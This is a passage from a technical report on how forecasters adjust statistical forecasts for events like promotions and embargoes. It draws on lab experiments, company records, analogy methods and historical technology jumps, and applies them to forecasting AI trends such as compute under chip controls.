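Each kind of distraction affected forecasts on its own. In the fitted model, forecasts are about 22% higher when the past promotion doubled sales than when it raised them by half, almost exactly the difference the averaging rule predicts. Each extra positive statement raised forecasts by about 3%.

The evidence that executives adjusted too little is weaker. The means are close to 50% because a few large adjustments offset many small ones. Higher statistical forecasts also went with larger adjustments, the opposite of what anchoring on those forecasts would produce. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to the design, since this time they had not varied the statistical forecasts at random, and the forecasts rose and fell with the latest sales figure. The experiment therefore confirms that irrelevant details distract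 experienced people, but does not show how far they anchor on the statistical forecast.

Participants in both experiments may have felt that entering 50% every time was too easy to be what the researchers wanted. That could explain why they moved away from 50%, but not why most of them moved down. Forecasters in companies also make unnecessary changes, sometimes to show that they care about the forecast.

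### Forecasts that already include the event

In *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023) gave some participants a statistical forecast that already allowed for a promotion, along with statements about it. These participants tended to misread the statements and adjust too much, which resembles double counting and made the forecasts less accurate. De Baets and Harvey found almost no bias with a similar forecast, but their participants had no statements to react to.

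Breaking the task into parts seems to help. In an experiment reported in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* (Sroginis, 2021), software split up the written information so that participants could weigh it piece by piece. Their forecasts improved, and they made fewer and smaller adjustments.

### Language models making the adjustment

In August 2023, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru asked 123 business students and five language models to forecast the same 24 sales series from an Australian food manufacturer (*Human vs Large Language Models*, 2023). GPT-4 was about as accurate as the students, whose average error was roughly 14%. Promotions raised the students' error by about 3 percentage points and that of the older ChatGPT-3.5 by about 30. A statistical forecast that allowed for promotions didn't significantly help the students or GPT-4.

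A more recent system was much better at estimating the effect of holidays. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the travel company Trip.com that revises a statistical forecast of daily ticket sales. For the 2026 Spring Festival, the statistical forecast had an average error of 263% because it stayed at the pre-holiday level while sales collapsed. Prophet, which had the holiday dates, had an error of 156%. The agent replaced the statistical forecast with sales from the 2025 festival, which cut the error to 33%. To avoid double counting, the agent is also instructed to leave the forecast unchanged if it already reflects the event.

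The agent copied the last event, which was a mistake when Fildes and colleagues' participants did it. This worked for the agent because the festival has a similar effect every year, whereas the participants' sales figures from a single past promotion were mostly noise. But the test covers only one air route, and Liao and colleagues didn't compare the agent with human planners. The gains were also uneven, and for the Qingming holiday the agent's error was 29%, compared with 31% for Prophet.

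The evidence is mixed on whether language models anchor as people do, and much of it concerns older models. *AIM-Bench* (2025) found anchoring in the inventory decisions of most models tested, including GPT-4.1. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites an 11-model comparison in which larger models and reasoning models anchored less. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), GPT-4 and two other large models made largely rational forecasts of simulated series, while smaller models made human-like errors. None of these tests involved adjusting a trend for a rare event.

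### What carries over to AI forecasts

Breaks in AI trends differ from these promotions, which are frequent, last one period and leave the trend unchanged. Participants could learn the promotions' average effect from a chart or a briefing, and a real retailer would know the outcome within weeks. Export controls, for example, have few precedents, their effects may build up over years, and a forecaster may never learn what would have happened without them.

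The 30% figure therefore can't serve as a correction factor. Multiplying every adjustment by five thirds would assume that AI forecasters fall short by as much as the students did, but companies' own records often show forecasters expecting too much from an event. Relying on the last event can also be reasonable. If only one earlier case exists and the forecaster has no other information, the weighting formula gives a second case half the weight, compared with almost none in the laboratory.

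Unproven details probably distract AI forecasters too, since they distracted both students and executives. News that a laboratory has doubled its research budget or hired a famous scientist is much like the statements about promotions. Before adjusting for such news, a forecaster should check what followed similar news in the past and whether such events already contributed to the trend.

The experiments also support estimating the event's effect separately and building it into the statistical forecast, because only this kind of help nearly removed the bias. The forecaster then has to resist adjusting the result again.

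Anchoring could affect both branches of a two-branch forecast. De Baets and Harvey's participants made forecasts that were too low for periods with the event and too high for periods without it. An AI forecaster who makes the same mistake will put the branches too close together, understating both the effect of a slowdown and the growth if none occurs.

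## Company records of adjusted forecasts

When company planners raise a statistical forecast for an event they expect, they often raise it too far, or raise it when sales turn out lower than the original forecast. Students in Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal's experiment instead raised forecasts too little, by 30% when 50% was right.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software projected future sales from past sales. Planners then met colleagues from sales, marketing and production and revised the forecasts for promotions, price changes and other events that the software left out. These revisions improved accuracy on average at three of the four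 companies. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse, and downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

### Upward and downward adjustments

The study's working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives detailed figures for 66,068 forecasts of 1,536 products. The three manufacturers forecast one month ahead and adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer forecast one week ahead and adjusted 8% of forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. The table shows the average percentage error after excluding the most extreme 2% of cases. It also shows the median error, which a few very large misses barely affect.

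| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, but a few very bad ones raised the average error. The planners picked the right forecasts to raise, since the median statistical forecast in this group was 10% below actual sales. After adjustment, the median was 9% above actual sales, so the planners had raised the forecasts about twice as much as they should have. Their downward adjustments moved the median forecast from 14% above actual sales to 2% below.

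Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report an average gain of 3.6 percentage points from the manufacturers' adjustments. If the planners had made only the downward adjustments, the gain across the same forecasts would have been about 9 points.

Large adjustments were more often in the right direction than small ones. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the larger half were right 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners risk a large change only when they have good information, and hedge with a small one when they don't. But when Fildes and colleagues tested a rule that cancelled the smaller half of all adjustments, it brought no reliable gain, so the harm in small adjustments is mostly the time they waste.

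Later evidence is no more favourable to adjustment. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically reduced bias and improved accuracy for only around half of the products. Downward adjustments again did better than upward ones. Planners made poor use of relevant information and seemed to react to irrelevant factors, as laboratory participants did.

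### How much of the harm comes from the error measure

Percentage errors make upward adjustments look worse than they are. Forecasting 200 when sales are 100 gives an error of 100%, while forecasting 100 when sales are 200 gives an error of 50%, though both miss by 100 units. In *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010) therefore compared errors in units. For each product, they divided the average error of the adjusted forecasts by that of the statistical ones, then averaged the logarithms of these ratios.

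At one consumer goods company, upward adjustments left the average percentage error at 26% but reduced the error in units by about 12%. Downward adjustments reduced the error in units by about 20%, so they still helped more, but by a smaller margin. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) used more data from one of the original four companies and also found that adjustments helped on average by this measure.

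However, the choice of measure doesn't explain everything. *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) applied the same ratio to weekly forecasts from a household goods manufacturer. In promotion weeks, the adjusted forecasts had errors 14% larger than the statistical ones. The statistical forecasts were typically far too low, and the adjusted ones too high. Most adjustments reduced the error, but a few very large upward ones added more error than the others removed.

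Trapero and colleagues also built an intervention model whose only extra input was the list of promotion weeks. It estimated the effect of promotions from earlier ones, and its errors were 7% smaller than those of the statistical forecasts. A combination of this model and the planners' forecasts was the most accurate, which means the planners had useful information that the model lacked.

### Why economists' adjustments help more often

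Economic forecasters also adjust the output of their models, with better results. McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, published a comparison in 1990 of four prominent US forecasters' published forecasts with the unadjusted output of their models. He measured each adjustment by the ratio

*J* = (published forecast − model forecast) ÷ (actual outcome − model forecast)

If *J* is 1, the adjustment removes all of the model's error. If *J* is between 0 and 2, the adjustment improves the forecast. A negative *J* means the adjustment went in the wrong direction, and a *J* above 2 means it went so far past the outcome that it made the forecast less accurate.

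Adjustment improved 62% of 841 forecasts made one quarter ahead. The share was 90% for short-term interest rates but 36% for imports. McNees points out that the models used quarterly data, while forecasters could already see the current quarter's interest rates. Forecasters had no such data on imports. Access to current data doesn't explain every result, since adjustments also improved most forecasts of corporate profits, which are published late. Forecasters also knew of events, such as strikes and droughts, that their models couldn't represent.

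Adjustment improved slightly fewer of the longer forecasts, 57% at one year and 58% at two years, but the data covered too short a period for firm conclusions. Two of the four forecasters made these longer forecasts worse more often than they improved them.

A planner who raises a forecast for a promotion usually has no early sales figures. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) covers drug sales forecasts in 35 countries. The experts' adjusted forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, and the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution.

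The four-company data also suggest that early signs of an event help forecasters make better adjustments. Adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales reduced the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that in the successful cases the event had already begun to affect sales.

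### Too little in the laboratory, too much at work

The company and economic studies both sorted adjustments by how they turned out.

| Adjustments | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 17% | 32% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 46% | 33% | 21% |
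| US economic forecasters | 46% | 28% | 26% |

Even ideal adjustments would miss in all three ways, because outcomes contain noise. But about half of the adjustments should be too small, since the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of an unbiased forecast. By that standard, the economists and the planners who lowered forecasts were nearly unbiased, while the planners who raised forecasts raised them too much.

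The company records conflict with the laboratory results partly because the promotions differed. The simulated promotions always raised sales, whereas a real one may be cancelled or fail. Suppose a promotion adds 50% to sales two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. A planner who always adds 40% underestimates every successful promotion, as the students did, but adds more than the average effect of 33%.

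The results also depend on which forecasts planners choose to change. Planners tend to choose those where their own estimate differs most from the software's, whereas in the experiments researchers decided which periods had a promotion. Some of the planners' estimates differ because the planner knows something the software doesn't, others because the planner is mistaken. If the mistakes are as large as the real differences, the weighting formula given earlier implies making only half of the intended change. This selection would affect upward and downward changes alike, so it can't explain why the upward ones were worse.

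Incentives explain much of the retailer's record. Its planners often entered the amount of stock they wanted to hold as their forecast, for example 550 units when they expected to sell 500. The drug company also preferred to forecast too high. But in an American survey that Fildes and colleagues cite, 70% of forecasters preferred to forecast too low.

The remaining explanation is wishful thinking, which Fildes and Goodwin favour for the manufacturers. Sales and marketing staff attended the forecasting meetings and were enthusiastic about their own promotions. The researchers checked whether planners had merely expected the promotions' effects too early. If so, the next adjustment should usually have been right, but 43% of upward adjustments made just after a wrong-direction one were wrong too. But nobody recorded what the planners believed, and a wish to please the sales department would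 produce the same pattern in the data as real optimism.

### Correcting adjustments from past errors

If forecasters go too far in a consistent way, their past errors show how much to scale back their adjustments. Fildes and colleagues fitted the equation

sales = *a* × statistical forecast + *b* × adjustment

If *a* and *b* were both 1, the planners' forecasts would need no correction. For the manufacturers, *a* was close to 1 in both directions, while *b* was 0.45 for upward adjustments and 0.99 for downward ones. The best correction was therefore to cut upward adjustments by more than half and leave downward ones unchanged. For the retailer, *b* was 0.27 for upward adjustments and 0.62 for downward ones.

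The researchers then tested such corrections on later forecasts that they had not used for fitting. The average error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts fell from 42.5% to 32.9%. That was no better than the 32.3% of the unadjusted statistical forecasts, although the corrected forecasts had a lower median error (19% against 21%). Correction helped the retailer more, cutting the average error of its raised forecasts from 48% to 27%, compared with 30% for the statistical forecasts.

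A simpler rule is to halve every adjustment, which is the same as averaging the statistical and adjusted forecasts. This reduced the average error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts to 38% but increased the error of their lowered forecasts from 30% to 49%. Applying the same discount to every adjustment can therefore cancel the benefit of the good ones.

Corrections can also stop working. Planners who know that software will halve their adjustments may double them, or take less care over them.

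### Adjusting an AI trend

Most of these forecasts were made a week or a month ahead. Forecasts of AI trends are often made years ahead, so the weights above don't apply to them. The conditions under which adjustment helped are a better guide.

The case for adjusting a forecast is strongest when the forecaster has data that the fitted line leaves out, such as chip deliveries for the current quarter. It is weak when the only reason is that the last few points look too high or too low. The line should also stay where it is if it is unclear which way the expected break would move the trend, or if the change would be too small to check. For example, METR's estimates for the most capable models are too imprecise to show whether moving the line by one month was right.

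Upward adjustments don't necessarily deserve more suspicion than downward ones in AI forecasting. Companies want higher sales, so their records don't show whether forecasters are biased towards high numbers or towards the numbers they want. An AI forecaster may hope for fast progress, or may have argued in public that progress will slow. It makes sense to give the closest checks to adjustments that suit the forecaster, whatever their direction. Someone who wants to be ready for rapid progress should plan for the upper end of the forecast range rather than raise the central forecast. Raising it would repeat the retailer's mistake of confusing a forecast with a stock target.

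Forecasters need to record the reason for each adjustment and its size, because memory is unreliable. Three of the four companies had software with a field for notes, but the planners used it so erratically that they couldn't explain their past adjustments from it. When a forecast with an unexplained adjustment fails, nobody can tell whether the event didn't happen, the event had a smaller effect than expected, or the baseline was already wrong. A useful record for an AI trend would give the baseline forecast, the event, its probability and its expected effect if it occurs. Listing the size of the adjustment for each reason separately also makes double counting easier to spot.

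Learning a correction from such records takes many resolved cases. The manufacturers' upward weight of 0.45 came from 1,367 adjustments and has a standard error of about 0.02. If adjustments to AI trends were equally noisy, 100 resolved cases would give a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Ten cases would give an interval from about 0 to 0.9, which barely helps a forecaster choose between ignoring the adjustments and accepting them almost in full. Ten forecasts that all depend on the same export control provide even less information, because they will tend to be right or wrong together. With so few cases, the forecaster can at least publish the baseline next to the adjusted forecast, so that both forecasters and their readers can keep track of the difference, as McNees advises.

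## Adjustment by analogy and the record of past technologies

Few people who forecast AI trends will ever see the outcomes of enough of their own adjustments to learn from them, so they have to use evidence from other cases. They may compare a chip embargo with earlier embargoes, or a new training method with earlier inventions. Such comparisons often go wrong because people stop at the first case that suits them. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of a planned oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it because officials thought the port of Milford Haven in Wales was the closest comparison, and they looked no further. But Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

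### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure, called structured analogies, that makes people search more widely. It has five steps.

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, lists its potential outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
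4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome closest to what happened in that case.
5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

Green and Armstrong expected experts to be better at supplying information than at combining it, so the rule makes the final forecast. The results support their expectation. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

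To test the method, Green and Armstrong emailed descriptions of eight real conflicts to experts on conflict or forecasting. In one, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. In others, artists occupied a gallery to demand government support, and a telecommunications company made a hostile takeover bid. Each description listed three to six possible outcomes for the experts to choose from. The main results also appear in the published article, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

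| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Forecasts from structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts, but their accuracy ranged from 8% for the takeover to 92% for the dam. A single analogy helped little, since experts who tried the method but couldn't think of any similar case were right 34% of the time, almost as often as those who thought of only one.

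Experts with several analogies may have done better because they knew more about that kind of conflict, not because they used the method. Green and Armstrong didn't assign people to methods at random, and no experiment can assign how many analogies someone remembers. General experience in conflict management doesn't explain the difference, since experts with five or more years of it did slightly worse than the others. The 60% figure is also imprecise, because its 95% interval would be roughly 40% to 80% for 23 independent forecasts.

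Using more of each expert's analogies did not help. Green and Armstrong tried four rules that combined all the analogies, and these were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule that used only the most similar one. Discussion with colleagues made no difference either.

### From outcomes to sizes

All of these forecasts were choices from a list. The same method could help estimate whether a government will tighten, keep or relax a chip rule, and so how likely each branch of a forecast is, but not how much the rule reduces training compute. Forecasting the size of an effect requires adapting the effect seen in an old case to the new one.

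People tend to adjust forecasts by finding a similar past case and changing its result a little. According to *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* (Hoch and Schkade, 1996), this works reasonably well when outcomes are highly predictable and badly when they are not. People also forget useful cases or recall unusual ones that don't fit. Lee, Goodwin and colleagues (2007), in *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks*, found that software that helps forecasters find and adapt similar sales promotions improved accuracy.

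Software can also do the whole task of forecasting by analogy. The program in *Applying case-based reasoning to forecasting retail sales* (McIntyre, Achabal and Miller, 1993) picks the past promotions most like the planned one and adjusts the sales of each for the differences. On two products, it was about as accurate as the retailer's expert buyer.

The most encouraging result comes from films. *Demand Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes a test by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer on the box office revenue of 19 unreleased films. Raters chose similar films from a database and scored their similarity, and the researchers adjusted the resulting forecasts for advertising and sequels. The errors were less than half those of two regression models. But forecasters of AI chip controls have very few precedents, unlike film forecasters, who can draw on many past releases with known revenues.

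New government policies are closer to the AI case. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two policies in an EU country. One subsidised laptops for university students, and the other offered parents training in internet safety and a short broadband subscription. Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty used semi-structured analogies, which meant listing and rating analogies and then making their own forecasts.

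Ten more experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The last five met in person, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the outcome.

| Quantity | Outcome | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
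| Time until half of the students took part | 3.5 weeks | 214% | 146% | 111% | 71% |
| Parents trained | 52% | 47% | 41% | 27% | 5% |
| Parents certified | 31% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 36% |
| Parents who took up broadband | 15% | 146% | 191% | 167% | 100% |
| Average | | 95% | 87% | 69% | 43% |

The small advantage of analogies over unaided judgment depends on one question, the one about weeks. Without it, the average error is 65% for unaided judgment and 72% for analogies. Even on that question, the more expert half of the unaided group was off by only 1.9 weeks on average, compared with 5.1 weeks for the more expert users of analogies. Most participants recalled only about one analogy per policy, so they had little basis for comparison.

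Analogies didn't reduce people's overconfidence either. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time, but the ranges contained it 38% of the time with unaided judgment and 36% with analogies.

The meeting did best, but its five members were all highly experienced and produced only one forecast per question. The comparison also favors the meeting because the table gives the error of its joint forecast, in which individual mistakes could cancel out, while the other columns average the errors of individuals.

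Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami repeated the comparison with business students in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. The students read a disguised account of a real space mission and predicted what share of its objectives it had achieved. They chose from five bands of 20 percentage points, so random guesses would be right 20% of the time. The students were right 22.64% of the time with unaided judgment, 27.27% with analogies and 57.14% in groups that discussed their analogies.

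These figures are weak evidence for analogies. They are consistent with 12 right answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the number of right answers may have stayed the same while the number of participants fell. The group result is consistent with four right answers from seven groups, although the paper mentions eight groups. If each group had a 27% chance of being right, there would be about a 9% chance of four or more of the seven being right. The same students also used all three methods within about a week, spent longer on the later ones, and had internet access during the group discussions.

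The evidence that analogies beat unaided judgment is weak when the task is to estimate sizes. The strongest result comes from films, where forecasters had a database to search and adjusted their estimates systematically. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can copy that approach by compiling the cases before making any estimates and writing down how each case differs from the target.

### Reference classes

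Reference class forecasting uses a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, rather than only the closest one. The forecaster collects the outcomes of these cases and uses their distribution as the forecast. The forecaster should depart from it only with evidence that the new case differs in a way that matters. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed the method for large construction projects, whose planners often underestimate costs.

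Green and Armstrong retell an anecdote that shows why the method can help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team designing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools, and its members expected to have a proposal ready in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member with the most experience of such projects how similar teams had fared. He replied that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The experienced member had known how similar teams fared but hadn't used that knowledge when making his own estimate.

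Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call reasoning from the details of a case the inside view, and reasoning from the results of similar cases the outside view. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal use this distinction in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion events* (2016) to explain why reasons for a promotion's success or failure can distract forecasters from the average effect.

It is often hard to decide which class a case belongs to. A chip embargo is an example of an economic sanction, of an embargo on advanced technology and of an embargo on computing hardware. A narrow class contains few cases, while a wide one may contain cases that differ systematically from the target. If single cases have a standard deviation of σ, the class has *n* cases, and its true average differs from that of cases like the target by *b*, then

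expected squared error of the class average = σ² ÷ *n* + *b*²

Suppose a forecaster can use 3 close cases or 30 looser ones, with σ = 0.3 log units in both classes, and the close cases have no systematic difference from the target. The average of the close cases then has a typical error of 0.17 log units. The average of the looser cases is more accurate only if their systematic difference from the target, *b*, is below 0.16 log units, or about 18%. The forecaster can't use the three close cases to check whether *b* is that small, because their average is uncertain by more than that.

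With enough data, forecasters can test how well different reference classes predict past outcomes. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) does this for company sales. Embargoes are too rare for such a test. An AI forecaster can instead choose the class before looking at its outcomes, which makes it harder to pick one that supports a preferred forecast, and publish the estimates from two or three reasonable classes.

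### Jumps in past technologies

For new inventions, the main reference class comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to explosives. (The introduction to Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a summary of the project, puts the number at 37.) The researchers measured how many years ahead of its previous trend each new data point was:

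size of jump in years = (progress since the last point ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last point

Suppose a measure has grown by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, the measure has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years. The researchers extrapolated exponentially when the trend looked exponential. They classed jumps of at least 100 years as large. Grace also judged which jumps were robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point was plainly outside it.

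Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
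| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

These cases are not a random sample, because the researchers looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused jumps and invited the public to suggest more. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

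Even as an upper limit, the rate depends on whether it is measured per year or per data point. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of trend, which implies a 0.3% chance of one over a three-year forecast. They also made up 1.4% of new data points, which implies a 35% chance over three years for an AI benchmark that gains ten data points a year. The historical data points were often decades apart, so neither rate transfers easily to a field that produces new models every month.

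Measuring jumps in years also makes them almost impossible to find in fast trends. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 131 days, so a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 250 million. A breakthrough that tripled the horizon overnight would count as a jump of only seven months. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but this is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

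The share of progress that came from jumps is easier to apply. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 16% of a trend's growth on a logarithmic scale. In the double-counting formula given earlier, *rm*, the contribution of past jumps, was therefore about 16% of the fitted slope *b*. If an AI trend matched this average, a forecaster who was certain that no such jump was coming would lower its growth rate by about a sixth. But the share varied widely between trends, most of which had no such jump.

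### How the choice of curve can remove a jump

The *Great Eastern*, a British passenger ship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts lacked a long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used warships of the Royal Navy for comparison. If warships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But their growth looked more like a hyperbola, a curve on which

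size = *k* ÷ (*T* − *t*)

Here *t* is the date, *k* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. Size doubles each time the time left until *T* halves, so growth keeps accelerating. On this curve, which goes to infinity in the late 1860s, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

Measured in years of progress, the jump could hardly have been bigger, because the curve predicted ships of any size within about that many years. The curve fitted past data better than an exponential did, but its forecast was terrible. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. An AI forecaster who removes a jump by switching to a steeper curve should therefore check what that curve predicts for the next few years.

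Dividing a trend into periods can increase the number of jumps found in it. AI Impacts found four jumps in land speed records, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress, after fitting separate straight lines to different periods. With a single straight line for the whole history, the same records contain no ten-year jump.

### Jumps that forecasters could have predicted

Trends in other measures can sometimes reveal a jump before it happens. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its initial speed. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the record of crossings before 1957 flew at 288 knots, so any missile that could cross the ocean would break the record by a huge margin. Someone following rocket speeds could have estimated the size and date of the jump in advance by working out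 when rockets would reach about 7,000 knots.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight followed a similar pattern. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, a speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. If the aircraft had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft did not have enough range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

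The same thing could happen on an AI benchmark that gives no credit for partly finished tasks. A model's score might stay near zero while its planning, coding and error correction all improve steadily, then jump once it can complete whole tasks. To anticipate such a jump, forecasters need to measure the separate abilities and know roughly what level each one has to reach.

Other jumps came without such warning. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that superconducted at around that temperature, and in 1987 a related one was found that superconducted above 90 kelvin. Some famous inventions caused no jump. US deaths from syphilis, for example, fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use.

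A jump can also mark the start of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 afterwards. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate of 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking.

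An AI forecaster needs the reverse figure, the share of jumps that led to faster growth. It could be much lower, because the trends contained 88 jumps of ten or more years' progress. Some of these did not lead to faster growth. For example, after the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### An analogy table for a chip embargo

AI Impacts looked only for jumps ahead of a trend, so a forecaster who expects an embargo needs other cases. For example, the forecaster might ask how long a country that loses access to advanced AI chips will take to make a working substitute. The table lists four technology embargoes and the time from each refusal to the first successful domestic version. The similarity ratings are illustrative.

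| Refusal | Home-made version | Years | Similarity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blocks Intel processors for Chinese supercomputing centres, 2015 | Sunway TaihuLight, with Chinese processors, 2016 | 1.3 | 8 |
| US refuses India a powerful Cray supercomputer, 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | 4 | 6 |
| Russia, under US pressure, drops a transfer of cryogenic rocket engine technology to India, 1993 | First successful flight of an Indian engine, 2014 | 20.5 | 4 |
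| US ends nuclear cooperation with Britain, 1946 | First British atomic test, 1952 | 6.2 | 3 |

The next table shows three estimates from these cases, in years, and how they change when the forecaster drops one case.

| Cases used | Most similar case | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Without the Chinese supercomputer | 4 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Without the Indian supercomputer | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
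| Without the Indian rocket engine | 1.3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Without the British bomb | 1.3 | 4 | 4.7 |

Green and Armstrong's rule of using the most similar case gives 1.3 years, and dropping that case triples the estimate. The geometric mean ranges from 3.2 to 8.0 years, depending on which case is dropped. The median is steadier, but dropping any one case would still move it by about a year.

The data for each case also depend on choices about what to count. The US blocked the Intel processors because of plans to upgrade a different machine, Tianhe-2. The upgraded version, with Chinese accelerator chips, joined the ranking of the world's fastest computers in 2018, and using it as the endpoint would make the gap about 3.3 years instead of 1.3. China had also been developing the Sunway processors for years before the refusal, so the 1.3 years don't measure how long it takes to start from nothing.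 The Indian supercomputer used imported processors, which a chip embargo would be meant to prevent.

The table also leaves out countries that never caught up, because they have no catch-up date. The Soviet Union was still behind in computing after four decades of Western export controls. Adding it as a case of at least 40 years raises the geometric mean from 5.1 years to at least 7.7 years.

The four cases vary so much that they hardly limit the forecast for a fifth. If the logarithms of the gaps follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval runs from about one month to almost 300 years.

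These gaps also do not translate directly into a loss of training compute, because the embargoed country's compute would keep growing. It could use stockpiled chips, buy weaker ones or rent computing power abroad. If its compute instead stood still while compute elsewhere grew fivefold a year, it would be behind by a factor of 8 after 1.3 years and 625 after 4 years.

Such a table is most useful before an embargo starts, when it can show how wide the range should be. Once data arrive, such as the measured effects of the AI chip controls that began in 2022, they should quickly outweigh the table. Based on the spread between these cases, τ in the weighting formula is about 1.1 log units. Even a rough measurement of the new embargo's effect on the same quantity, with a typical error of 0.5 log units (a factor of 1.6), would get a weight above 0.8.

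## Causal models of a compute slowdown

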